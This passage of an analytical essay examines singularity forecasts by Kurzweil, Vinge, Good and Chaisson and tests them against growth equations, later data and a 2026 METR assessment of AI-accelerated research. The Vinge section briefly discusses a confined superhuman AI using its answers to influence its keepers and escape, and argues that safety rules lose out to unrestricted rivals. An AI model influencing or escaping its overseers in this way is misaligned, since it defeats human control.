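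A cautionary precedent is the "Law of Acceleration" that the American historian Henry Adams announced in 1904, which he based on the doubling of coal output (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). Adams extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would become a vertical line no later than 2025.

### The equations

Kurzweil's model of computing has two quantities. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed:

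V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V

Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = kW, where k = C₁C₂. The solution, W = W₀e^(kt), is ordinary exponential growth from a starting stock of knowledge W₀, because better computers help people learn how to build better computers.

But Kurzweil found that the growth rate itself had risen. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century, and the speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. To explain this he adds N, the amount people spend on computation, and lets it grow exponentially too, as N = N₀e^(gt). Knowledge now grows with the total amount of computing, so dW/dt = C₂NV, and the solution is

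W = W₀ exp[(kN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

The exponent now grows exponentially, which is what "double exponential" means. Kurzweil's printed solution differs from this one. It simplifies to an exponent proportional to t², which would make the growth rate rise only in a straight line. This is a slip in the algebra and does little harm, because his assumptions do yield a double exponential and so does the curve he fits to the data:

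calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. Kurzweil estimates the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On the curve, $1,000 buys that capacity in about 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains in 2049.

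The second exponential has not held up. The curve requires a doubling in less than a year by 2020. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch found in 2022 that the speed of graphics processors per dollar, the measure that matters most for AI, had doubled only about every two and a half years since 2006. The fastest consumer graphics card in late 2022 cost about $1,600, or roughly $1,000 in 2001 dollars. Even with very low-precision arithmetic, it did some 660 trillion operations a second, a thirtieth of what Kurzweil expected. He says large errors in the brain estimate move his dates by only a few years, which is true if speed doubles every year. A factor of thirty is about five doublings, which take five years at that rate but more than twelve at one every two and a half years.

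Spending on computing did rise sharply, as Kurzweil assumed. His weaker assumption is that a given amount of computing always adds knowledge (W) at the same rate, however much people already know. A more general model is dW/dt = aW^φ, where φ measures how much existing knowledge helps with the next discovery. Kurzweil's simple model is the case φ = 1. If φ is below 1, because the easy discoveries come first, growth is slower than exponential, and exponentially growing investment raises it only to an ordinary exponential. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reported in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which suggests that φ is well below 1 for chips.

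If φ is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. With φ = 2, W = W₀/(1 − aW₀t), and the denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(aW₀). This is a finite-time singularity in the mathematical sense, which Kurzweil does not predict. He defines the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He states that growth rates will remain finite but will look vertical to people who have not enhanced their brains.

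He also writes that we are reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth turns explosive, but an exponential curve has no knee. A quantity that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large in ten years, but if we shrink the vertical scale by 1,024, the graph will look exactly as it does today, and the bend will again seem to be just ahead. The writer Kevin Kelly made much the same criticism in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outsider can hardly see, and not a point of infinite density. This reasonably defends the word "singularity", but how far ahead we can see depends on the observer, and we can't date that horizon from a growth curve.

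### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's most famous number is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress. The unit is a year of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and he holds that the rate doubles every decade. After t years the rate is therefore 2^(t/10), and the total for the century is the area under this curve:

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2)(2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

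Kurzweil does not show how he got his larger figure, but a shortcut accounts for it. If each decade is counted entirely at its final rate, the sum is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. The same shortcut reproduces two of his other figures. He expects a hundred years of progress within 25 calendar years (20 + 40 + 40), where the smooth curve gives 30, and in the 2005 book he credits the twentieth century with about 20 years of progress, where the smooth curve gives 14. He also suggests that the acceleration is itself speeding up, which would raise the total. In either version, the twenty-first century has about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, because ten doublings make 1,024.

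A bigger problem is that nobody knows what a year of progress is. By this formula, the world should have made 73 years of progress between 2000 and 2026 and should now be moving six times as fast as it did in 2000. People who work on AI may find that plausible, but it is harder to believe of houses or aeroplanes. In the United States, output per hour of work grew more slowly in the fifteen years after 2005 than in the ten years before. Kurzweil's evidence for the doubling is the shrinking interval between great events, which depends on which events one chooses.

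### From atoms to a universe that wakes up

Kurzweil divides all of history into six epochs. Each uses the previous epoch's way of handling information to produce a new one, a process he calls "indirection".

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Structures of atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve connections |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software |
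| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines working as one |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout space |

Atoms formed a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang. Carbon, which can bond in four directions, made large and varied molecules possible, and billions of years later some of these began to copy themselves. Eventually DNA stored a record of life's evolutionary experiments. In the third epoch, evolution through DNA produced animals with senses and nervous systems, which could detect and store patterns within a single lifetime. One species learned to model the world and test ideas in its head. Hands with opposable thumbs let that species put its ideas into practice, which started the fourth epoch. Kurzweil notes that the most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, while computers were doubling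 their capacity every year. He adds that neither brain size nor computer capacity alone determines intelligence.

The fifth epoch begins with the Singularity. Kurzweil expects machines to match the human ability to recognise patterns while keeping their existing advantages. They are fast, forget nothing, and can copy a skill from one another in seconds, whereas each person has to learn a language from the beginning. He expects humans to merge with these machines rather than be replaced by them. Billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would enter the brain through its capillaries and link its neurons to artificial ones. Since the biological part of the mind would stay the same size while the artificial part kept doubling, most human thinking would soon be artificial. Kurzweil insists that the result would still be human, because he defines our species by its attempts to go beyond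 its limits.

In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, this intelligence spreads from the Earth at close to the speed of light, or faster if physics allows, and rearranges matter to compute as well as possible. He calls this the destiny of the universe.

Kurzweil uses "evolution" for three different processes. In the first epoch, nothing reproduces, so there is nothing for selection to act on. In the second and third, evolution means variation and natural selection. In the fourth, people foresee what they want and work towards it. The epochs are alike in that each depends on the one before, but it doesn't follow that each must come faster than the last. A roof depends on walls, and walls depend on foundations, but this doesn't make each stage of building faster. Kurzweil has a real mechanism for acceleration in computing, where engineers use computers to design better ones, but he does not show that atoms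 or early cells had anything similar.

### Order, and whose purpose it fits

According to Kurzweil, order increases through the epochs. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* defines order as "information that fits a purpose", and the better the fit, the greater the order. Regularity alone does not count as order in this sense, since a sequence such as 010101… gives no new information after the first few digits. Random noise is unpredictable but meaningless. A recording of radiation from space does contain information, but doubling its length does not make it more deeply ordered.

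Order in this sense can rise while complexity falls. A physicist who replaces two theories with one has made physics simpler and better suited to its purpose. Kurzweil thinks more order usually brings more complexity, but not always.

Kurzweil's definition of order by purpose works well for technology, because engineers and customers have purposes. In his own example, the purpose of an investment program is to make money. For living things he names survival as the purpose, although no organism or designer set it. Biologists can still call survival an end in the harmless sense for which Pittendrigh coined "teleonomy". But survival does not rank living things in the order that Kurzweil needs. Bacteria have survived for more than three billion years. If order is fitness for survival, it is also not clear that humans have more of it than tapeworms, which have lost the guts their ancestors had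 and live very well inside other animals.

Before life existed, there was no purpose, not even survival, so by this definition a carbon atom had no order. Counting carbon as ordered because it is well suited to producing life, and life because it is well suited to producing minds, would make the law teleological, since each stage would get its purpose from a later one.

Kurzweil argues that growing order does not conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, because the law applies to closed systems and evolution is not one. In his account, evolution goes on amid chaos, takes its variety from that chaos and keeps what works, so that even an asteroid impact ends up deepening the order. He is right that the system is open, and for life on Earth that is enough to remove the conflict, as Bunn's calculation showed. But the surrounding chaos only supplies variety, while sunlight makes the growth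 in order thermodynamically possible. His answer also cannot apply to the universe as a whole, which has no surroundings and is the subject of the sixth epoch.

### God as a limit

Near the end of his 2001 essay, Kurzweil writes that the purpose of life is to evolve and that the Singularity is the goal of our civilisation. He adds that evolution moves towards more knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, qualities that believers attribute to God without limit. Since even exponential growth is always finite, evolution approaches this idea of God but never reaches it. Strictly speaking, it does not even get closer, because every finite number is infinitely far from infinity. Kurzweil answered "Not yet" when the makers of a documentary asked him whether God exists.

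Fisher and Severini conclude that what began as a reflection on computer hardware became a claim about the built-in teleology of the universe, and they list critics who accuse Kurzweil of arguing like a preacher. Kurzweil anticipated the charge in the essay, where he explains that words such as "destiny" and "spiritual quest" describe where evolution ends up, and that his forecasts depend on economics, not on those words. Whenever his own company improved its speech-recognition software, sales rose. The previous version then sold for perhaps a quarter of the price, and the company could not give away the one before that. At least one competitor that fell behind went out of business. He argues that thousands of firms under such pressure will keep making machines more intelligent.

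The economic argument is a good defence of the forecasts about computers, because a firm's hope of profit explains the next version without any cosmic purpose. But it limits the law of accelerating returns to places where firms compete, which covers the fourth epoch and perhaps the fifth. There was no market when the first cell formed, and for the other epochs Kurzweil has only the pattern itself as support.

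### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published the best-known attack on Kurzweil's timetable, *The Singularity Isn’t Near*. They granted that a singularity might occur one day but thought it would take a very long time. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware. To get that software, researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045.

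Their main reason is what they call the complexity brake. The deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so understanding gets harder as it advances. The brain is an extreme case because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job, whereas a memory chip consists of billions of identical parts. Even a complete map of the brain would not be enough to understand how it works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, where a full diagram of the anatomy does not show an engineer how the parts work together in flight.

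Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his book but seemed not to have read it. His main argument was that the brain's design has to fit into our DNA. By his estimate, the whole human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, which is smaller than many programs, and only half of that concerns the brain. The brain must therefore repeat similar circuits many times, and most of its detail must come from learning, which machines can do too. He also denied that software lags behind hardware, citing a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000.

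The argument from the genome shows that the recipe for a brain is short, but a short recipe can be very hard to understand. The recipe for a protein is typically only a few hundred letters long, yet biologists needed half a century, and eventually AI, to predict protein shapes reliably. In Bennett's terms, the brain may have a short description but still be logically deep. Allen and Greaves were right on this point. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how every region of the brain works, and they are still very far from that.

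The brake did not stop AI, however, because engineers built it from scratch. They trained large artificial neural networks, which only loosely resemble the brain, on enormous amounts of text, without a detailed theory of how the brain works. Kurzweil's date for capable machines has therefore held up much better than his account of how people would build them.

### The dates

By 1999 Kurzweil was predicting human-level AI for 2029. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, writes that Kurzweil chose 2029 because he expected machines to reach a trillion operations a second by then. This must be a mistake, since an American supercomputer had passed that speed in 1996, and Kurzweil put the brain's capacity 20,000 times higher. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge converses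 in writing with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil gave the date for the Singularity, 2045, in his 2005 book.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates, 2029 and 2045, but changed his description of 2045. In 2005 he expected the artificial intelligence created in 2045 alone to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. He now emphasises that people will multiply their own intelligence a million times by merging with machines. He places humanity in the fourth epoch, close to the fifth, and expects people to start connecting their brains to computers in the 2030s. ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reports that he still stood by 2029 and the millionfold increase in September 2026.

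The forecast for 2029 looked reckless in 1999, but by 2026 the heads of several AI companies were giving similar or earlier dates. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kapor's bet requires two-hour interviews, which are a much harder test.

Other dates have slipped. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. American life expectancy rose by less than two years over that decade, and he now expects the turning point in the early 2030s. In 2005 he expected machines of the 2020s to build almost any product from cheap raw materials, molecule by molecule, and no such machine exists. His forecasts have been most accurate for information products and least accurate for technologies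 that rearrange matter or living tissue. This bears on the later epochs, which consist largely of rearranging matter.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) restates the law of accelerating returns without appealing to destiny or God. It describes the singularity as a continuation of the accelerating rise in complexity and capability that began with life. The proposed mechanism comes from evolutionary developmental biology, the study of how changes in embryos contribute to evolution. Organisms keep a set of reliable core processes and produce new forms by recombining them or switching them on in different places, much as inventors recombine existing inventions. This is more specific than Kurzweil's remark that each stage builds the next, because it explains how old parts can make new ones easier to produce.

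Erden argues that the AI of 2025 lacked this mechanism. When engineers train a neural network on a new task, it tends to lose its skill at old ones, and it has no clear modules to reuse. A singularity would therefore need a new kind of AI that could add to its knowledge without damaging what it already had. This diagnosis may be too narrow, because developers already use AI systems to write much of the code for the next ones. Improvements can therefore build on each other through the research process even if no single network learns continuously. Erden also sets aside whether the growth would continue, level off or proceed by S-curves. This version could support an extraordinary burst of progress, but it gives no reason to expect one in 2045.

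## Vernor Vinge: a singularity that needs no cosmic law

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) predicted a change as great as the one Kurzweil expects, but sooner, and he did not rely on any law of history. He taught mathematics at San Diego State University and left in 2000 to write fiction full-time, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. He asked what would happen to invention once the inventors were more intelligent than humans.

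### Von Neumann and Good

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design some of the first electronic computers, applied the mathematical idea of a singularity to human history in a conversation with Stanisław Ulam. Ulam paraphrased the conversation from memory in 1958, the year after von Neumann died. They had discussed how technology kept accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam's paraphrase does not mention thinking machines, and Vinge (1993) observes in *Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress speeding up.

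Vinge's idea of ultraintelligent machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

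Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. His definition guarantees a first improvement but doesn't determine how each later gain compares with the one before. Suppose the first machine is 10% better at design than its makers, and each later gain is four-fifths of the previous one. The gains add up to 10 + 8 + 6.4 + … = 50%, so progress levels off there. In general, if the first gain is a and each gain is r times the last, the total is a/(1 − r) when r is below 1. When r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

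Vinge took up the idea in a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, where he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, which we cannot see into. He made the full case ten years later at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote there. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

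### Why progress would jump

Vinge lists four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is awake and more intelligent than any person, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman themselves. Biologists might improve the human brain directly. Having several routes makes Vinge more confident, since only one has to succeed, but he points out that the first three all depend on better hardware. If hardware stopped improving, those three would probably fail together.

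He then explains why a superhuman mind would speed up everything else. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die with it. People can simulate outcomes in their heads, which Vinge thinks lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would bring a similar jump in speed. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive in the next century.

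This is a better mechanism than Kurzweil's for the step from apes to engineers, but a simulation is only as accurate as its model. A mathematician can test an idea by thinking, but testing whether a pill prevents heart attacks over ten years takes ten years, unless there is a model of the body that doctors can trust. So faster thinking would speed up some fields far more than others, and mathematics and software would be among the first.

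The last part of Vinge's argument is that we cannot foresee what will happen once superhuman minds exist. Science-fiction writers who tried to stay faithful to science had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place such minds millions of years away and write about galactic empires in the meantime, but now their extrapolations put superhuman minds only decades away. Vinge is right that we cannot foresee the ideas of someone much cleverer than we are, but we can still foresee some things. A city pigeon can predict quite well where office workers will drop crumbs without knowing why they go to offices.

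### Competition in place of destiny

Vinge thinks that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that bans one ensures that somebody else gets it first. He holds that this would be true even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. Teilhard was also sure of his outcome, but only because he thought the universe could not fail, whereas Vinge's argument requires just that rivals do not trust each other.

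Vinge takes the "if" seriously. He cites the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who argued against the possibility of machine minds. He also reports a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, whose participants disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Others thought single neurons might do so much that computers were short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, he wrote, engineers would fail to automate the design of new hardware, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The result would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress. Teilhard gave no comparable description of what the world would look like if he was wrong.

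Competition doesn't always prevent restraint. Biologists have known how to clone mammals since the 1990s, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Vinge can easily explain this, because a cloned baby gives a country no advantage over its rivals. Nuclear weapons are a stronger counterexample, since they bring an enormous advantage and many states that could build them have chosen not to. Still, nine states have them, and Vinge's argument requires only one group to build superhuman intelligence. He shows that stopping its development would be very difficult, but not that it would be impossible.

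### Fears, and the case for amplifying people

Good had hoped for a docile machine. Vinge replied that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked us to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than we do. In one week of the masters' time, the prisoner has about 19,000 years to plan an escape. Thinking alone would not free the prisoner, but the masters keep him for his answers, and each answer is a chance to influence them.

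Vinge calls a human-level mind that runs fast "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, as a human mind does from a dog's; he doubts that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. He also rejects built-in safety rules, because any rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour those more dangerous machines.

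Vinge thought human extinction was one possible result, but that it might not be the most frightening. Superhuman minds might use human-level ones as components, some doing nothing but processing signals and others so devoted to one task that we would consider them insane. He thought people could still influence how the change began, as a small push can start an avalanche, but admitted that the right push might not be obvious.

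Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification, his name for using computers to make people cleverer, would be safer than building separate minds. He also thought it would be easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain. He proposed groups that work as a single "combination organism", closer partnerships between artists and machines, and direct links to the nervous system. He thought even a link carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick from menus.

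He also proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Organisers tried this, and for some years such teams beat computers playing alone. Then chess programs became so strong that a human partner added little. Amplification may therefore be a stage on the way to independent machines, at least for tasks as well defined as chess.

Vinge admitted that he was disappointed by the argument that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building artificial minds. Amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", and millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch, without that history, might be kinder.

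### The cosmic language that remains

The essay does use some cosmic language. Vinge begins by comparing the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Near the end he places it in a "larger tradition of change and cooperation" that may be older than life. He is thinking of the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and of the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that partnership between organisms drives evolution. In his last sentence he endorses the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that "God is what mind becomes" once it exceeds our comprehension.

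Vinge's comparison with early humans gives his argument some support, because their rise is the one known case in which a new kind of mind made change much faster. He admits that he has "only analogies" for describing the aftermath. One case is weak evidence, but it would be no weaker if humans had evolved by luck on a single planet, so his argument does not need a trend in nature.

Vinge discusses cooperation after he has argued that the Singularity will happen, when he considers which ethics could survive if minds could merge or copy parts of themselves. His forecast would stand without this discussion or the mention of Dyson's God, whereas Teilhard's certainty in *The Phenomenon of Man* that humanity will converge depends on Omega.

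### Three schools

In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools.

| School | Main claim | Leading example |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, and we can extrapolate the curve | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds greater than ours will make the future very hard to predict | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds will set off a runaway | Good |

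Any of these claims could be true without the others. Technology accelerated through much of the nineteenth century without a superhuman mind. If engineers took three centuries to build one such mind and it never managed to improve itself, its plans might still baffle us. An intelligence explosion could also have a predictable result, if the machines wanted something simple. In their strongest forms, the schools conflict, because Kurzweil cannot extend his curves smoothly past 2045 if nobody can predict anything beyond the arrival of superhuman minds.

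Vinge bases his date for the Singularity on the steady improvement of hardware, defines the event by superhuman intelligence, and follows I. J. Good in expecting it to be sudden. If he misjudged the hardware trend, his date would be wrong, but the rest of his argument would still hold.

### The window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge wrote in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. That forecast still has four years to run, whereas Good's had failed by 2000.

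The most direct evidence on Good's loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They estimate that since October 2025 Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half. They think AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the present speed-up.

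Both numbers are uncertain. The main measurement puts the pace at 1.9 times its earlier level, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The share due to AI is even harder to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Part of the acceleration may also have come from a new method rather than a loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up in three of four measures and links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

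People are still part of the process. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. So the loop in 2026 looks more like Vinge's intelligence amplification than like Good's machine designing its successor.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much amplification this takes. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. AI speeds up only the algorithms, so they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × computing). With computing unchanged, doubling or tripling progress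 requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and pictures researchers who live through ten days for every day outside, which is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*, where he takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The doubling has already refuted the view that a shortage of computers for experiments would block any large gain from extra labour. The shortage could still limit progress later and keep r below 1. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in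 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR's other measure is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is expected to complete half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original measurements showed the horizon doubling every four months. At that rate, starting from about one hour in March 2025, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, by late 2028. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

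The doubling time of AI time horizons is fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and each changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of more than two. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

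A more serious doubt is whether the test tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with records of work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would delay the working-year horizon by about five doublings, or some twenty months, which would still put it just inside Vinge's window. However, Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the date could slip much further.

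Judgement is also a weak point. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its researchers found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Even in this area, the newest models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

It is now a reasonable bet that machines will do AI research better than people before the end of 2030, though few people would have taken that bet in 1993. Vinge could still be right about the date but wrong about a runaway intelligence explosion if each round of improvement turns out harder than the last.

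## Rising complexity without purpose: energy flow and functional information

Several scientists hold a position between Vinge's forecast, which needs no law of nature, and Teilhard's, which needs both a law and a purpose. They hold that complexity rises across the universe for reasons that physics can describe, but that nobody intended it. On this view, stars, bacteria and computers all belong to one process that has a direction but no set endpoint. Testing the idea requires a quantity that rises, and its defenders have proposed different ones.

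### Energy per kilogram

In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, Chaisson (2014) ranks everything from galaxies to jet engines by energy rate density, the energy flowing through a system each second divided by its mass. He divides by mass because a star handles far more energy than a flower, yet he considers any living thing plainly more complicated than a star.

The Sun radiates 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is about 2 ergs per second per gram, or 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A person who eats 2,800 kilocalories a day uses about 130 watts. For a 65-kilogram person, that is 2 watts per kilogram, ten thousand times the Sun's value, and the Sun's total output is higher only because its mass is so large.

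| System | Chaisson's value in watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Reptiles | 0.3 |
| Flowering plants | 0.7 |
| Maize and similar crops | 2 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Birds | 9 |
| Early farming societies | 10 |
| World society today | 50 |
| Societies that use the most energy | 200 |
| Modern fighter jet | 8,000 |

Chaisson explains the rise in complexity by a kind of selection. Every system can last only within a certain range of energy flow, because too little starves it and too much destroys it, as when a star explodes. When conditions change, systems that make good use of larger flows may outlast the others. He finds no purpose in this, and writes that his arrow of time "points at nothing particular in space, and certainly not humanity".

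The jump from the Sun to living things would survive any dispute about the data, but the finer rankings are much less convincing. By Chaisson's figures, maize ties with humans at several times the value of reptiles, and birds outrank all three. He accepts the result for birds, since flying is complicated, and regards such overlaps as normal in a messy universe. Bacteria are a bigger problem. In 2008 the biophysicist Anastassia Makarieva and colleagues compared some 3,000 species and found that average resting rates for most groups, from bacteria to mammals, lie between about 0.3 and 9 watts per kilogram. By this measure, life may have progressed rather little in three billion years. Chaisson also notes that his main graph plots systems on the path that led to humankind. Medawar complained that Teilhard followed only the lineages whose brains grew, and the same complaint applies to this graph.

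The Earth is also an awkward case. Chaisson estimates that its energy rate density was about 10 ergs per second per gram when the planet was young and molten. The figure for its interior today is 0.00000005. It fell by a factor of 200 million while the Earth separated into a core, a mantle and a crust, which most people would call a gain in complexity. Chaisson replies that the heavy flow of energy caused this separation and that the interior has changed little since. His reply is sensible, but it suggests that energy rate density measures how active a system is rather than how complex it is.

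His values for societies depend on a questionable choice of mass. He divides all the energy people use by their body mass alone, although most of that energy flows through engines, furnaces and buildings. A group led by the biologist Ron Milo estimated in 2020 that human-made objects weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dividing the world's 19 trillion watts by that mass gives less than 0.02 watts per kilogram, which is lower than the value for any plant in Chaisson's survey.

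### One transition among many

In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), Chaisson says he thinks some machines are already more complex than their makers, but he calls the technological singularity "only one of many notable events throughout natural history". The others include the first stars and galaxies, the origin of life, the first many-celled organisms and the birth of language. He expects people and machines to coexist and perhaps help each other, as plants and animals do.

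Earlier transitions were also enormous, but that does not make the next one safe. When bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago, the gas was poisonous to many organisms then alive. Most large mammals in the Americas died out around the time people spread there. Chaisson himself writes that most complex systems have gone extinct.

Chaisson's data also could not have revealed the kind of singularity Vinge had in mind. The early electronic computer ENIAC has an energy rate density of 6 watts per kilogram, the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s has 32, and a recent laptop has 28. ENIAC did about 5,000 additions a second, and the laptop does billions. Chaisson suggests that the energy rate density of computers roughly parallels Moore's law, but from the Cray-1 to the laptop it fell slightly while the number of transistors on a chip rose many thousandfold. He notes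 that he is measuring complexity, not intelligence, so superhuman intelligence could arrive without a visible rise in his graph.

Historians tell a similar story in big history, which covers everything from the Big Bang to the present. David Christian, who did most to establish the field, divides the story into eight thresholds: the Big Bang, stars, heavier chemical elements, the Earth and solar system, life, human collective learning, farming and the modern world. At each threshold, existing ingredients combine under suitable conditions to form something with new properties. Stars, for example, needed hydrogen, gravity and slight unevenness in the early gas. The thresholds are a good way to organise a course, but they are not evidence for a law, because Christian picked the ones that matter most to human beings. Chaisson calls such history "compelling, yet provincial" for the same reason.

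### A law of increasing functional information

The astrobiologist Michael Wong, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and seven colleagues make a more ambitious proposal in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023). They list ten classical laws of physics, on motion, gravity, heat, electricity and magnetism, and observe that none is about increasing complexity. They think a law is missing and that it concerns functional information, a quantity the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003 to study molecules such as RNA.

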